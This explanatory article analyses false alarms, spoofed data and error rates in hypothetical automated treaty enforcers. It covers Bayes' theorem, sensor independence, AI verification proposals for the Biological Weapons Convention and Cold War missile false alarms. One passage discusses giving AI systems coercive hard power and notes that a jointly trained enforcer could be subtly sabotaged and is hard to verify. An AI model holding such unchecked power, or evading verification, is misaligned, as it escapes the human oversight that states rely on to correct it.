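# False alarms, spoofed evidence and errors in automated treaty enforcement

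## What an automated treaty enforcer is and the errors it can make

An automated treaty enforcer is a system that checks monitoring data for treaty violations and penalises states it finds in breach, with little or no human decision-making. No such system exists, but software already helps people monitor treaties, and some writers on AI and war want to give machines the power to punish. Such a machine could penalise a state for a violation that never happened, either because it misread genuine data or because someone fed it false data.

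People currently enforce treaties, and they do it slowly. Under treaties between two states, each side usually inspects the other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties of 1959 to 2015 and found this arrangement in 95% of the bilateral cases. Treaties with many members rely more on international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Inspectors report what they find, and governments then argue about what it means and whether to act.

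### From sensor to penalty

Suppose two rival states, A and B, ban underground nuclear tests and use an automated enforcer to monitor them both. A third state, C, has not joined the treaty and would gain from a quarrel between A and B. Enforcement has four steps: sensing, classifying, finding a violation and responding.

Instruments do the sensing. Seismometers record ground motion, samplers collect radioactive gases from the air, and satellites photograph the ground. The nearest real counterpart is the International Monitoring System, a network of 337 facilities that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization uses to watch for nuclear explosions. Automation mainly changes how much of the instruments' output a person looks at, and makes little difference to the instruments.

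A classifier then labels each event by type, such as earthquake, mine blast or nuclear test, usually with a probability for each type. A human analyst who doubts a reading can call the mine to check whether there was a blast, but software can do the equivalent only if its designers gave it a way to request that information.

Even when it is certain that a nuclear explosion took place under B's soil, someone still has to decide whether B's government carried it out and whether the treaty forbids it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves the judgement about a breach to its member states. An automated enforcer that makes this judgement instead needs either rules that engineers write in advance or an AI system that interprets the treaty's text case by case. Writing rules requires A and B to settle their disagreements about the wording before any incident, and they may fail to notice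 some of them. If they use an AI system to interpret the text, they agree to accept interpretations they have not yet seen.

The response might be the loss of a trade benefit or, in the boldest proposals, military force. When governments handle enforcement themselves, weeks or months often pass between an accusation and a penalty, and the accused state uses that time to explain itself. Software removes this delay unless the treaty requires one. Each step also uses the previous step's output, so a false seismic record can lead to a false classification, a false finding and then a penalty, even when every later component works as designed.

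### The case for a machine that can punish

The argument for such a machine starts from the question of why states go to war when fighting harms both sides and there is almost always a settlement both would prefer. One explanation, which *AI takeoff and nuclear war* takes from the political scientist James Fearon, is that states cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose state B is about to build a superweapon. State A could pay B to promise never to use it, and both might do better than in a war. But A has no reason to believe the promise once B has the weapon, so A may prefer to attack now.

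Within a country, people can trust a contract because courts and police will punish whoever breaks it. Rival great powers have never trusted a common institution with enough force to do the same for them. Some writers on AI therefore suggest giving AI systems hard power, meaning weapons and the ability to coerce. They think an AI could come with strong guarantees that it will follow a particular set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. The rivals' own AI systems might work out the terms. Political leaders would need to prefer the result to alternatives such as a pre-emptive war or a rival that outguns them within months, but they would not need to trust it absolutely.

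One advantage of an automated enforcer is speed, which matters where a dangerous technology changes in months and a diplomatic inquiry takes years. Another is that it can apply the same rule to every state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point about human inspectors, arguing that states find it harder to dismiss findings as politically motivated when they come from a neutral secretariat than when they come from a rival.

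The remaining advantage is that no government can block the penalty to protect a friend. Some treaties let one member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that members have historically not used this right when the suspect had a great power as its patron. For a future treaty on AI, they propose that an anomaly in the use of computing power should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to make an accusation. Their proposal would make only the start of an inspection automatic, while a full enforcer would also impose the penalty automatically.

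Advocates of AI with hard power acknowledge that verification is difficult. Access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, is not enough to show how the model will behave. One party could subtly sabotage a system that both parties trained together, and any tool for checking the enforcer must itself be checked. The advocates answer that verification only has to be good enough for a deal, and that joint training, mutual inspection of weights or joint custody of them might achieve this. They add that large-scale concealment is hard, and that states facing a terrible alternative may accept some uncertainty and small expected losses. They present this answer as a guess. Higher stakes could instead make a state less willing to accept any uncertainty.

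This defence works better against hidden violations than against false accusations. If concealment is hard, the enforcer will probably catch B building a large weapons programme, but that is little help when B has hidden nothing and must show that a tremor was only a tremor. Whether the expected losses stay small also depends on how often the enforcer errs and how severely it responds. A single mistaken strike by a machine that controls weapons could do more harm than the violation it was meant to deter.

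### Assistants and treaty-following agents

Most practical proposals for AI in treaties involve no penalty. In one group of proposals, AI sorts information and people decide what to do with it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives a detailed example. Software would compare states' reports with scientific publications, budgets and procurement notices. It might flag a sudden change in purchasing, or a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and the state concerned would receive the reasoning and have a period to reply in writing before any formal consultation. The article rules out using AI as an automated arbiter of compliance. A false alarm in this arrangement would lead to an awkward letter and some extra staff work, provided that the analysts actually review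 the flags.

*Treaty-Following AI* describes a different approach, using agents that generally carry out their own government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If A ran its weapons laboratories with such agents, they would decline to help prepare a nuclear test. An agent that misread the treaty might block a lawful project of A's or go along with an unlawful one, but it would not punish B. Part of the attraction is that A and B might then rely less on intrusive monitoring, which can expose secrets. However, the agents restrain only the work that a state gives them. They would not stop A's human staff from preparing a test on their own, so A and B might still want some outside monitoring.

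### The US proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

The most prominent official proposal in this area is to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate and no agreed way to check for violations. Negotiators spent years on a binding verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

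The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no plan followed, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account on a disarmament blog. On 22 October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted a "suite" of trustworthy tools for the convention's "enforcement, verification and implementation". Five days later, it said in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements generally.

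Fluegel (2025) noted in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant". Specialists disagreed about how useful AI would be, but Fluegel found none who expected it to close the verification gap alone. Verification is difficult because the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot readily tell one programme from the other.

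American officials gave their fullest explanation at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The United States' flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), said AI could contribute to implementation, verification and enforcement. In his presentation, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, described more modest uses: helping governments complete their annual reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, tracing the source of an outbreak and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The Trench reports that the speakers avoided questions about how to establish that such a system works and how to maintain confidence in it. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), part of a running record of the convention's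 meetings, also noted many unresolved aspects, though it described DiNanno's presence as a sign of political attention.

By February 2026 the convention's members had agreed that their 2027 review conference should create a working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted the group to look only at Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons, but many delegations resisted. In August negotiators settled almost all of the disputed list of the group's topics, although the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding". When the August session opened, the only working paper was from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

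That left five days of negotiation, with export controls still in dispute, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The last session opened on 7 December 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* listed a path on compliance and verification among the topics under discussion. The negotiators decide by consensus, so one delegation can block the whole report. Even if they succeed, they will only have created a forum where someone could propose an AI system. The American statements use the word "enforcement" but describe no penalty or procedure for imposing one.

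### Counting errors

An enforcer can err either by finding that a state broke the treaty when it did not (a false positive) or by missing a real violation (a false negative).

| | The state broke the treaty | The state did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer finds a violation** | Correct detection | False positive |
| **Enforcer finds none** | False negative | Correct clearance |
| **Rate to watch** | Detection probability: correct detections ÷ all real violations | False positive rate: false positives ÷ all innocent events |

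If B carries out ten secret tests and the enforcer flags nine, its detection probability is 90%. If 2,000 earthquakes and mine blasts shake the two countries and the enforcer flags 20 of them, its false positive rate is 1%. The share of alarms that are real depends on both figures and on how rare violations are.

Both rates depend on the decision threshold, the probability of violation above which the enforcer acts. Suppose the classifier puts the chance that a tremor was a nuclear test at 70%, and nobody disputes the other facts. An enforcer with a 60% threshold punishes B, but one with a 95% threshold does not. Lowering the threshold catches more real tests but also mistakes more earthquakes for tests. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the designers need better sensors, a better classifier or additional evidence.

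One overall false positive rate can also hide unequal treatment. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review article, 113 members of the Biological Weapons Convention submitted reports on their activities in the year it examined, and 74 kept them restricted. A system trained only on public reports would have the most data on the minority that published theirs, and might flag those members most often. Similarly, if A publishes far more data than B, an enforcer could apply the same threshold to both and still accuse A more often.

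### Honest and induced errors

An enforcer's errors can be honest, meaning that nobody intended them, or induced, meaning that somebody caused them deliberately. Both kinds can be about what happened, who did it or what the treaty means.

An automated enforcer could make an honest mistake about the event, such as taking an earthquake under B for a nuclear test. A Soviet warning system made this type of mistake in 1983, when it reported American missile launches that had not happened. C could cause the enforcer to make the same mistake about B by secretly adding false readings to the seismic data.

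An enforcer can be right that an explosion happened but wrong about who caused it. For example, if a device goes off under the sea, the enforcer might blame B because B's coast is nearest. C could cause this mistake deliberately by setting off the device itself and leaving traces that point to B.

The enforcer can also make mistakes about meaning, even when it has every physical fact right. B might run an experiment that releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy, sincerely believing that the treaty allows it, and the enforcer might count it as a test. C could encourage that reading by planting forged negotiating records among the documents the enforcer consults. This problem is worse in biology than in seismology. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the same material can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, and Vogel warns in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI systems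 have a limited ability to infer intent. A system could correctly identify a fermentation tank, its owner and its contents and still be unable to determine whether B had broken the treaty.

The cause of an error affects what will prevent it. More seismometers help prevent accidental errors about the event if the instruments fail independently, because several are unlikely to fail at once. They help less against C, which can try to corrupt several together and can choose when to do it. They also do little to show who set off a real explosion. Engineers can estimate the rate of accidental errors from past earthquakes and mine blasts, but the rate of errors C induces depends on what C stands to gain, and C has more reason to try when the penalty for B is heavier and more certain.

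## Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

Even if C never interferes, an enforcer with a very low false positive rate can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. When violations are rare, the enforcer examines thousands of innocent events for every violation, so wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them can easily produce more false alarms than there are violations.

Suppose the enforcer screens 10,000 tremors under A and B each year, and one of the two states carries out a secret nuclear test about once a decade. The enforcer detects 90% of real tests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent tremors. Over ten years, it screens 100,000 tremors and raises about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. Only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

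Statisticians call this last figure the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real violations. It follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let b be the base rate (the share of all events that are violations), D the detection probability and F the false positive rate. Then:

positive predictive value = (b × D) ÷ (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

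The numerator is the share of all events that are violations and trigger an alarm, and the denominator is the share that trigger an alarm for any reason. In the example, b is 1 in 100,000, D is 0.9 and F is 0.001.

The theorem can also be written in odds, which are easier to use when evidence arrives in stages. Before any alarm, the odds that a given tremor is a test are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by D ÷ F, or 900. That is strong evidence, but a test was so unlikely beforehand that the odds rise only to about 1 to 111. A minister who hears that the system clears 99.9% of innocent tremors might conclude that a flagged tremor is 99.9% likely to be a test, when the right figure is 0.9%.

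A classifier's output can contain the same mistake, because the classifier learns how common each type of event is from its training data. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification*, Kassa and Dugda (2025) tried seven standard algorithms on 460 seismic events, and the best one labelled 93.5% of them correctly. However, 160 of those events were nuclear explosions. If nuclear tests were that common under A and B, 99.8% of the example enforcer's alarms would be real, with the same sensors and software. Accuracy is also a poor guide when violations are rare, because a program that never reported a nuclear test would be right about 99,999 of the 100,000 tremors.

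Larger and more careful studies also tend to use artificial mixtures of events. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on 8,000 recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States, divided equally between earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as rockfalls, and noise. The best models labelled over 92% correctly. However, earthquakes made up 90% of the labelled records from which the test recordings were drawn. Equal groups are a fair way to compare models, but an enforcer's designers would have to correct a model's probabilities for the real mixture of events before comparing them with a decision threshold.

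### Why independence matters more than the number of sensors

The enforcer can reduce false alarms by adding a second check. Suppose it checks every flagged tremor against air samples, which show radioactive gas after 90% of nuclear tests and after 1% of innocent tremors. If the two checks make their errors independently, the second removes 99 of the 100 false alarms in a decade. This leaves 0.81 correct alarms for each false one, so about 45% of alarms are real. A third independent check of the same quality would raise this to about 99%, but the enforcer would then miss 27% of nuclear tests, because a nuclear test would have to trigger all three checks.

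These figures collapse if the tests tend to fail together. If half of the seismic false alarms also fool the air samplers, about 50 false alarms survive each decade and the positive predictive value is under 2%. Much smaller overlaps also do serious damage:

| Share of the first test's false alarms that always fool the second | False alarms left per decade | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
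| None | 1.0 | 45% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 29% |
| 5% | 6.0 | 12% |
| 10% | 10.9 | 7% |
| 50% | 50.5 | 1.6% |

Adding more sensors with the same weakness does not help. Suppose the designers require ten additional sensors to agree with the first, and half of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger all ten. There would still be about 50 false alarms each decade, but the chance that a real violation triggers all eleven sensors would fall to 31%. Only 0.6% of alarms would then be real, a smaller share than with the first sensor alone.

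Sensors fail together when they share a cause of error. A mine collapse that resembles an explosion may resemble one at every seismic station, because all the stations record the same ground motion. Two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled records may make the same mistakes. Air sampling is valuable because it depends on different physics. For example, a factory that makes medical isotopes can release radioactive xenon without producing a seismic signal.

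It is also hard to prove that errors are independent. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, treat the readings at different seismic stations as independent once their model has accounted for an event's location, depth, time and size. They call this a reasonable working assumption but acknowledge that factors outside the model may still link the stations. To measure a 1% overlap between two tests that are each usually right, engineers would need results from both tests on many false alarms, which a new enforcer would not have.

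### Moving the threshold

Another remedy is to make the first test stricter. How much this helps depends on how well the classifier separates real tests from innocent tremors. Suppose it gives every tremor a suspicion score, and the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width. If the curves lie just far enough apart to give the example's figures of 90% and 0.1%, moving the cut-off score has these effects:

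| False positive rate | Detection probability | False alarms per decade | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 54% | 1 | 35% |

With a stricter cut-off, the enforcer can reduce false alarms to one a decade only by missing almost half of all real tests. The second independent test achieved the same reduction but missed only 19%, because it added new information. The table's figures also depend on the bell curves being accurate far out in their tails, where engineers have few real cases to check them against. A false positive rate of 0.001% is one error in 100,000 innocent events, which is ten years of data in this example.

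Test-ban monitoring has reasons both to lower and to raise its detection threshold. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026) notes that false detections grow exponentially as the threshold falls, which is why standard processing discards some genuine weak signals. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) observes that missing even one event is a very serious error when monitoring for nuclear tests. In its own search for aftershocks of North Korean tests, that study still ignored some probable aftershocks, because a false event dated before a test would have spoiled its comparison. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and false positives do much more harm when an enforcer imposes penalties than when a monitoring body only reports.

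### How rare nuclear tests are, and how noisy the automatic lists are

The example's base rate of 1 in 100,000 is close to the real rate of nuclear explosions among recorded events. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* (Ali and Alamneh, 2025) counts 815,005 events in the test-ban organisation's final reviewed bulletin for 2000 to 2024. The only known nuclear explosions in those years were North Korea's six tests, or about 1 event in 136,000. North Korea never signed the treaty, so none of the six was a violation by a member.

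These are only the known tests, and a base rate calculated from them will be too low if others stayed hidden. DiNanno, the American arms control official, has claimed that a secret test took place at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, on 22 June 2020. According to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the test-ban organisation reported no seismic events consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date, which could mean that there was no test or it was too small for the network to detect. But even if the network had missed as many tests as it detected, the rate would be only about 1 in 68,000.

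Software has to establish that an event occurred before anyone can ask whether it was a nuclear test. At the organisation's International Data Centre in Vienna, programs pick out signals at individual stations and group those that might come from one source. They publish automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts then review the last list, delete or correct bad entries and add events that the software missed.

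Most entries in the first automatic list are wrong. Cohen and colleagues examined 587,407 entries from October 2013 to November 2023 and found that only 41.6% matched an event in the analysts' list. They counted a match when the two entries lay within five degrees and 60 seconds of each other and shared signals from at least two stations. Some of the remaining 58% were therefore distorted versions of real events, and others were combinations of unrelated signals.

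Software can easily combine unrelated signals into a false event because there are so many of them. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reports that the network records many thousands of detections a day and that up to 90% of them are false. The Data Centre requires signals from at least three stations for a valid event, but the software searches so many possible combinations that some will meet this requirement by chance. The test would be demanding if the time and place were named in advance. The grouping software also traditionally ignored stations that recorded nothing, even when a real event of that size should have reached them.

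The same lists also miss real events. In 2013 Arora and colleagues put the share of events missed at nearly a third for the magnitudes of interest. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* that analysts had added about 20% of the events in their list by hand. Ali and Alamneh put this share at about 17% for the final bulletin and report that most of the events the analysts recovered were below magnitude 4.

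Nearly every entry would turn out to be an earthquake or nothing at all, so none of these errors is itself a false accusation of nuclear testing. They matter because an automated enforcer would work without the analysts who now review the raw list before anyone makes a judgement. Its classifier would have to assess entries with no real event behind them, as well as the earthquakes and mine blasts its designers trained it on.

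### What machine learning has changed

Machine learning first helped with the missed events. Arora and colleagues built NET-VISA, a program that uses Bayes' theorem to find the set of events that best explains both the signals and their absence at stations that should have detected something. In tests on seven days of data, it cut missed events by about 60% without adding false ones. Since January 2018, analysts have used it to suggest events they might have overlooked. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, estimate that it increased the number of events in the analysts' list by about 4.6%. The gain is much smaller than 60% partly because the analysts were already finding many of the missing events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a later research system that works from the raw waveforms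 and found more small events with the same share of false ones.

Progress on false events is more recent. Cohen and colleagues developed a method that imitates an analyst's reasoning. For each entry in the automatic list, it estimates how likely each of 45 stations was to detect an event of that size at that place. It then scores how well a real event would explain which stations did and didn't detect a signal, when the signals arrived and how strong they were. A simple classifier turns the scores into a probability that the event is real.

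The researchers trained the method on data up to October 2022 and tested it on the following year's 61,658 entries. They set each classifier to keep 95% of the valid events, then compared how many invalid ones each rejected. A basic model that did not use the pattern of silent stations rejected 30%. Adding the pattern raised this to 59%, and a more complex, less interpretable model reached 71.7%. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, a related 2026 paper, reports a figure of just over 72%. It also found that when analysts had kept an event with a low score, the score often helped them find and correct a problem in the data.

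This would save analysts a lot of work, but the list would still not be reliable enough to act on. If 1,000 entries contain the usual 584 invalid events, the best model removes about 419 of them, along with 21 of the 416 valid ones. About 30% of the remaining entries would still be invalid. The measured error rates also may not apply in other settings. Sidik reported in *Eos* in 2026 that a different seismic detector performed less well outside the regions that supplied its training data, and a violator can choose to test somewhere unusual.

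### Error targets in nuclear material accounting

Nuclear safeguards show more clearly how officials set error targets, because inspectors compare a measured quantity with accounting records. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" as the opening stock plus additions, minus removals and the closing stock. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters.

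The glossary gives 8 kg as the amount of plutonium from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and 1% (one standard deviation) as the expected measurement uncertainty for the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. At a plant that handles 800 kg between stocktakings, the uncertainty is therefore 8 kg, the same amount that might be enough for a bomb.

With normally distributed errors, no threshold works well at such a plant. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must ignore any apparent shortfall below about 13 kg, and would detect a loss of 8 kg only 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting that loss, they must raise an alarm unless the plant appears to have gained more than 5 kg, which would flag 74% of honest balances. The IAEA therefore combines accounting with cameras, seals and other surveillance. A camera does not share the errors of a chemical measurement,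 so it provides the kind of independent test that the enforcer for A and B needed.

American rules set a detection target, and the false alarm rate follows from it. Under eCFR's *Process monitoring*, plants with weapons-usable material must have at least a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five "formula kilograms", a unit that gives plutonium more weight than uranium. They must detect it within three working days or seven calendar days, depending on the category of material. The same code defines the alarm threshold as a quantity calculated from the required detection probability and the standard deviation of the test (eCFR). If the standard deviation is one formula kilogram, a plant can meet the 95% target with a false alarm rate of about 0.04%. If it is two, the rate rises to about 20%, so a plant with imprecise measurements has to accept many more false alarms to comply.

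Plants must also investigate smaller differences in each process if they exceed both 25 grams and three standard deviations. Random error alone exceeds three standard deviations about 0.27% of the time, so a plant that runs 5,000 such tests a year could expect about 13 differences of that size with nothing missing. These false alarms are tolerable because an alarm leads to an inquiry. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company could resolve an alarm by finding that a clerical or calculation error was clearly the cause, and it had to telephone the regulator only about alarms it could not resolve in the approved time. An automated enforcer that went straight from alarm to penalty would need a far lower false positive rate than these plants do.

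### When states respond to the threshold

So far the example has assumed one secret test a decade, whatever the enforcer does. But governments, unlike earthquakes, react to the detection threshold. Game theorists model this with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses how to look for violations and a state chooses whether to violate, each anticipating the other. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty developed much of the theory for nuclear safeguards, partly in their book *Compliance Quantified* (1996).

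In a simple version, a secret test is worth some amount g to B, and a penalty costs B an amount p. Let H be the chance that B suffers the penalty in a given year if it is honest, and V the chance if it violates the treaty. B gains from complying only if:

(V − H) × p > g

False positives weaken deterrence because they raise H. Suppose half of the 10,000 tremors occur under B, and the penalty is a year of sanctions, which additional alarms don't make harsher. With only the seismic test, an honest B can expect five false alarms a year and has a 99.3% chance of being under sanctions. Carrying out a secret test raises that chance only to 99.9%, so B would lose almost nothing by cheating. With the independent air samples as well, an honest B has a 5% chance of sanctions and a cheating B has an 82% chance. If sanctions harm B twice as much as a secret test benefits it, the enforcer that also uses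 air samples deters B. The enforcer that uses only the seismic test does not, even though it detects more secret tests.

If each alarm instead added a new penalty to the earlier ones, cheating would still increase B's penalties, but an honest B would receive about five a year and might leave the treaty.

The base rate therefore depends partly on the threshold. B has more reason to cheat if the enforcer becomes too strict about evidence, which lowers V, or too lax, which raises H. Designers who use the past rate of violations in Bayes' theorem cannot expect that rate to stay the same under a new enforcer.

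A violator also chooses how to cheat, so the average detection probability can be misleading. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, which takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, which removes it in small amounts. A test tuned to sudden losses may miss slow ones, so the American rules also require plants to look for trends. An event's location helps predict whether its entry is false, but Cohen and colleagues left location out of their final classifier because a state that knew where the classifier was most likely to reject events could conduct a nuclear test there.

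### Does successful deterrence explain the false alarms?

If B knows that the two-test enforcer will punish every alarm, and the penalty is large enough, B never tests, so every alarm is false. A defender of automated enforcement could argue that a positive predictive value near zero is a sign of success. Missile warning may be an example. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, perhaps partly because of deterrence, so every warning of one has been false.

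The argument is correct, but the share of alarms that are real is a poor guide to how many violations the enforcer prevents. Judging the enforcer requires comparing the violations it prevents with the number of innocent states it punishes. Suppose A and B would together carry out one secret test a year with no enforcer, and deterrence reduces this to one a decade. An enforcer that used only the seismic test and penalized each alarm separately would impose about 11 penalties for innocent tremors for every secret test it prevented. With the second test, it would impose about one such penalty for every nine secret tests it prevented. Most of the alarms in the first case and many in the second would be false, but the second enforcer would be much easier to defend.

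Low predictive value still matters to whoever has to carry out the penalty. If A's government can decide how to respond to each alarm and knows that B is deterred, it has good reason to think an alarm is false and do nothing. Once B expects that, it is no longer deterred. In equilibrium, B tests just often enough to make an alarm as believable as A requires. With the two-test system, B tests in about 6% of years if A will punish only when it is at least 50% sure, and in about 53% of years if A insists on being 95% sure. These figures assume that A has no further evidence and that B knows A's standard, but they show why demanding near-certainty can encourage violations when the evidence is weak. Better sensors would reduce the number of tests in this game without making A's alarms any more believable.

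An automated enforcer could avoid this problem because it would punish even when everyone expected the alarm to be false. That is the advantage of binding a machine in advance. But if deterrence works perfectly, every penalty falls on an innocent state, and both A and B know it. They would have a strong reason to switch the enforcer off after its first penalty, and if B expects that to happen, the threat will no longer deter it.

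Deterrence requires a large difference between what happens to states that cheat and to states that comply, but it does not require a penalty for every alarm. Using a sensitive alarm to start an inspection, and penalizing a state only if independent evidence confirms the violation, can preserve most of that difference while sparing most innocent states the penalty.

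## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1995 and how they were caught

During the Cold War, sensitive instruments often raised missile alarms, and officers looked for confirmation before anyone considered a nuclear strike. The famous false alarms include American ones in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. Whether an automatic system would have started a nuclear war in these cases depends on what evidence it required, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it would have.

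The American system used satellites to detect the infrared glow of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile itself some minutes later. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, whose computers sent results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. These three command posts also received some satellite and radar data directly.

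When a reading looked suspicious, officers at the four posts held a conference call. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 78 calls in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 concerned events that might have threatened North America. Only four events in those 18 months led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders. None of the roughly 3,850 calls concerned a real attack, as one would expect when attacks are so rare. The highest-level conference, which would have included the president, had never taken place.

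### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and its output had somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but officials refused for lack of funds.

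The warning looked convincing because it had been designed to imitate an all-out attack. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. In a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that these included more than 200 launched from submarines. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing.

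Brown wrote that officers had judged the threat false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data was on the live system for three minutes, and it took eight minutes for NORAD to assess that there was no attack. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Crews controlling Minuteman nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that nuclear bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

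### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages apparently began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the events of 3 June from documents that disagree on some details. In Eastern Daylight Time, they ran roughly as follows:

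| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile. |
| 02:29 | With its screen clear again, SAC tells crews to stop the engines but stay aboard. |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
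| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. Soon afterwards, a screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have already hit their targets. |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
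| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack. |
| 02:57 | The conference ends. |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false reading. |

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, according to Hart and Goldwater. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its information travelled by another route. NORAD could therefore contradict the warning, but it could not see what its computers were sending to everyone else.

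The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the backup centre's showed 9,000, but nobody raised an alert. After 3 June, engineers installed software to catch the error if it recurred, and NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. The error returned on 6 June, the new software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call ended.

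The chip may not be the whole explanation. Podvig points out that random 2s do not account for the 9,000 missiles in May or for the 6 that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June. According to the National Security Archive, Brown also told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that received the warnings.

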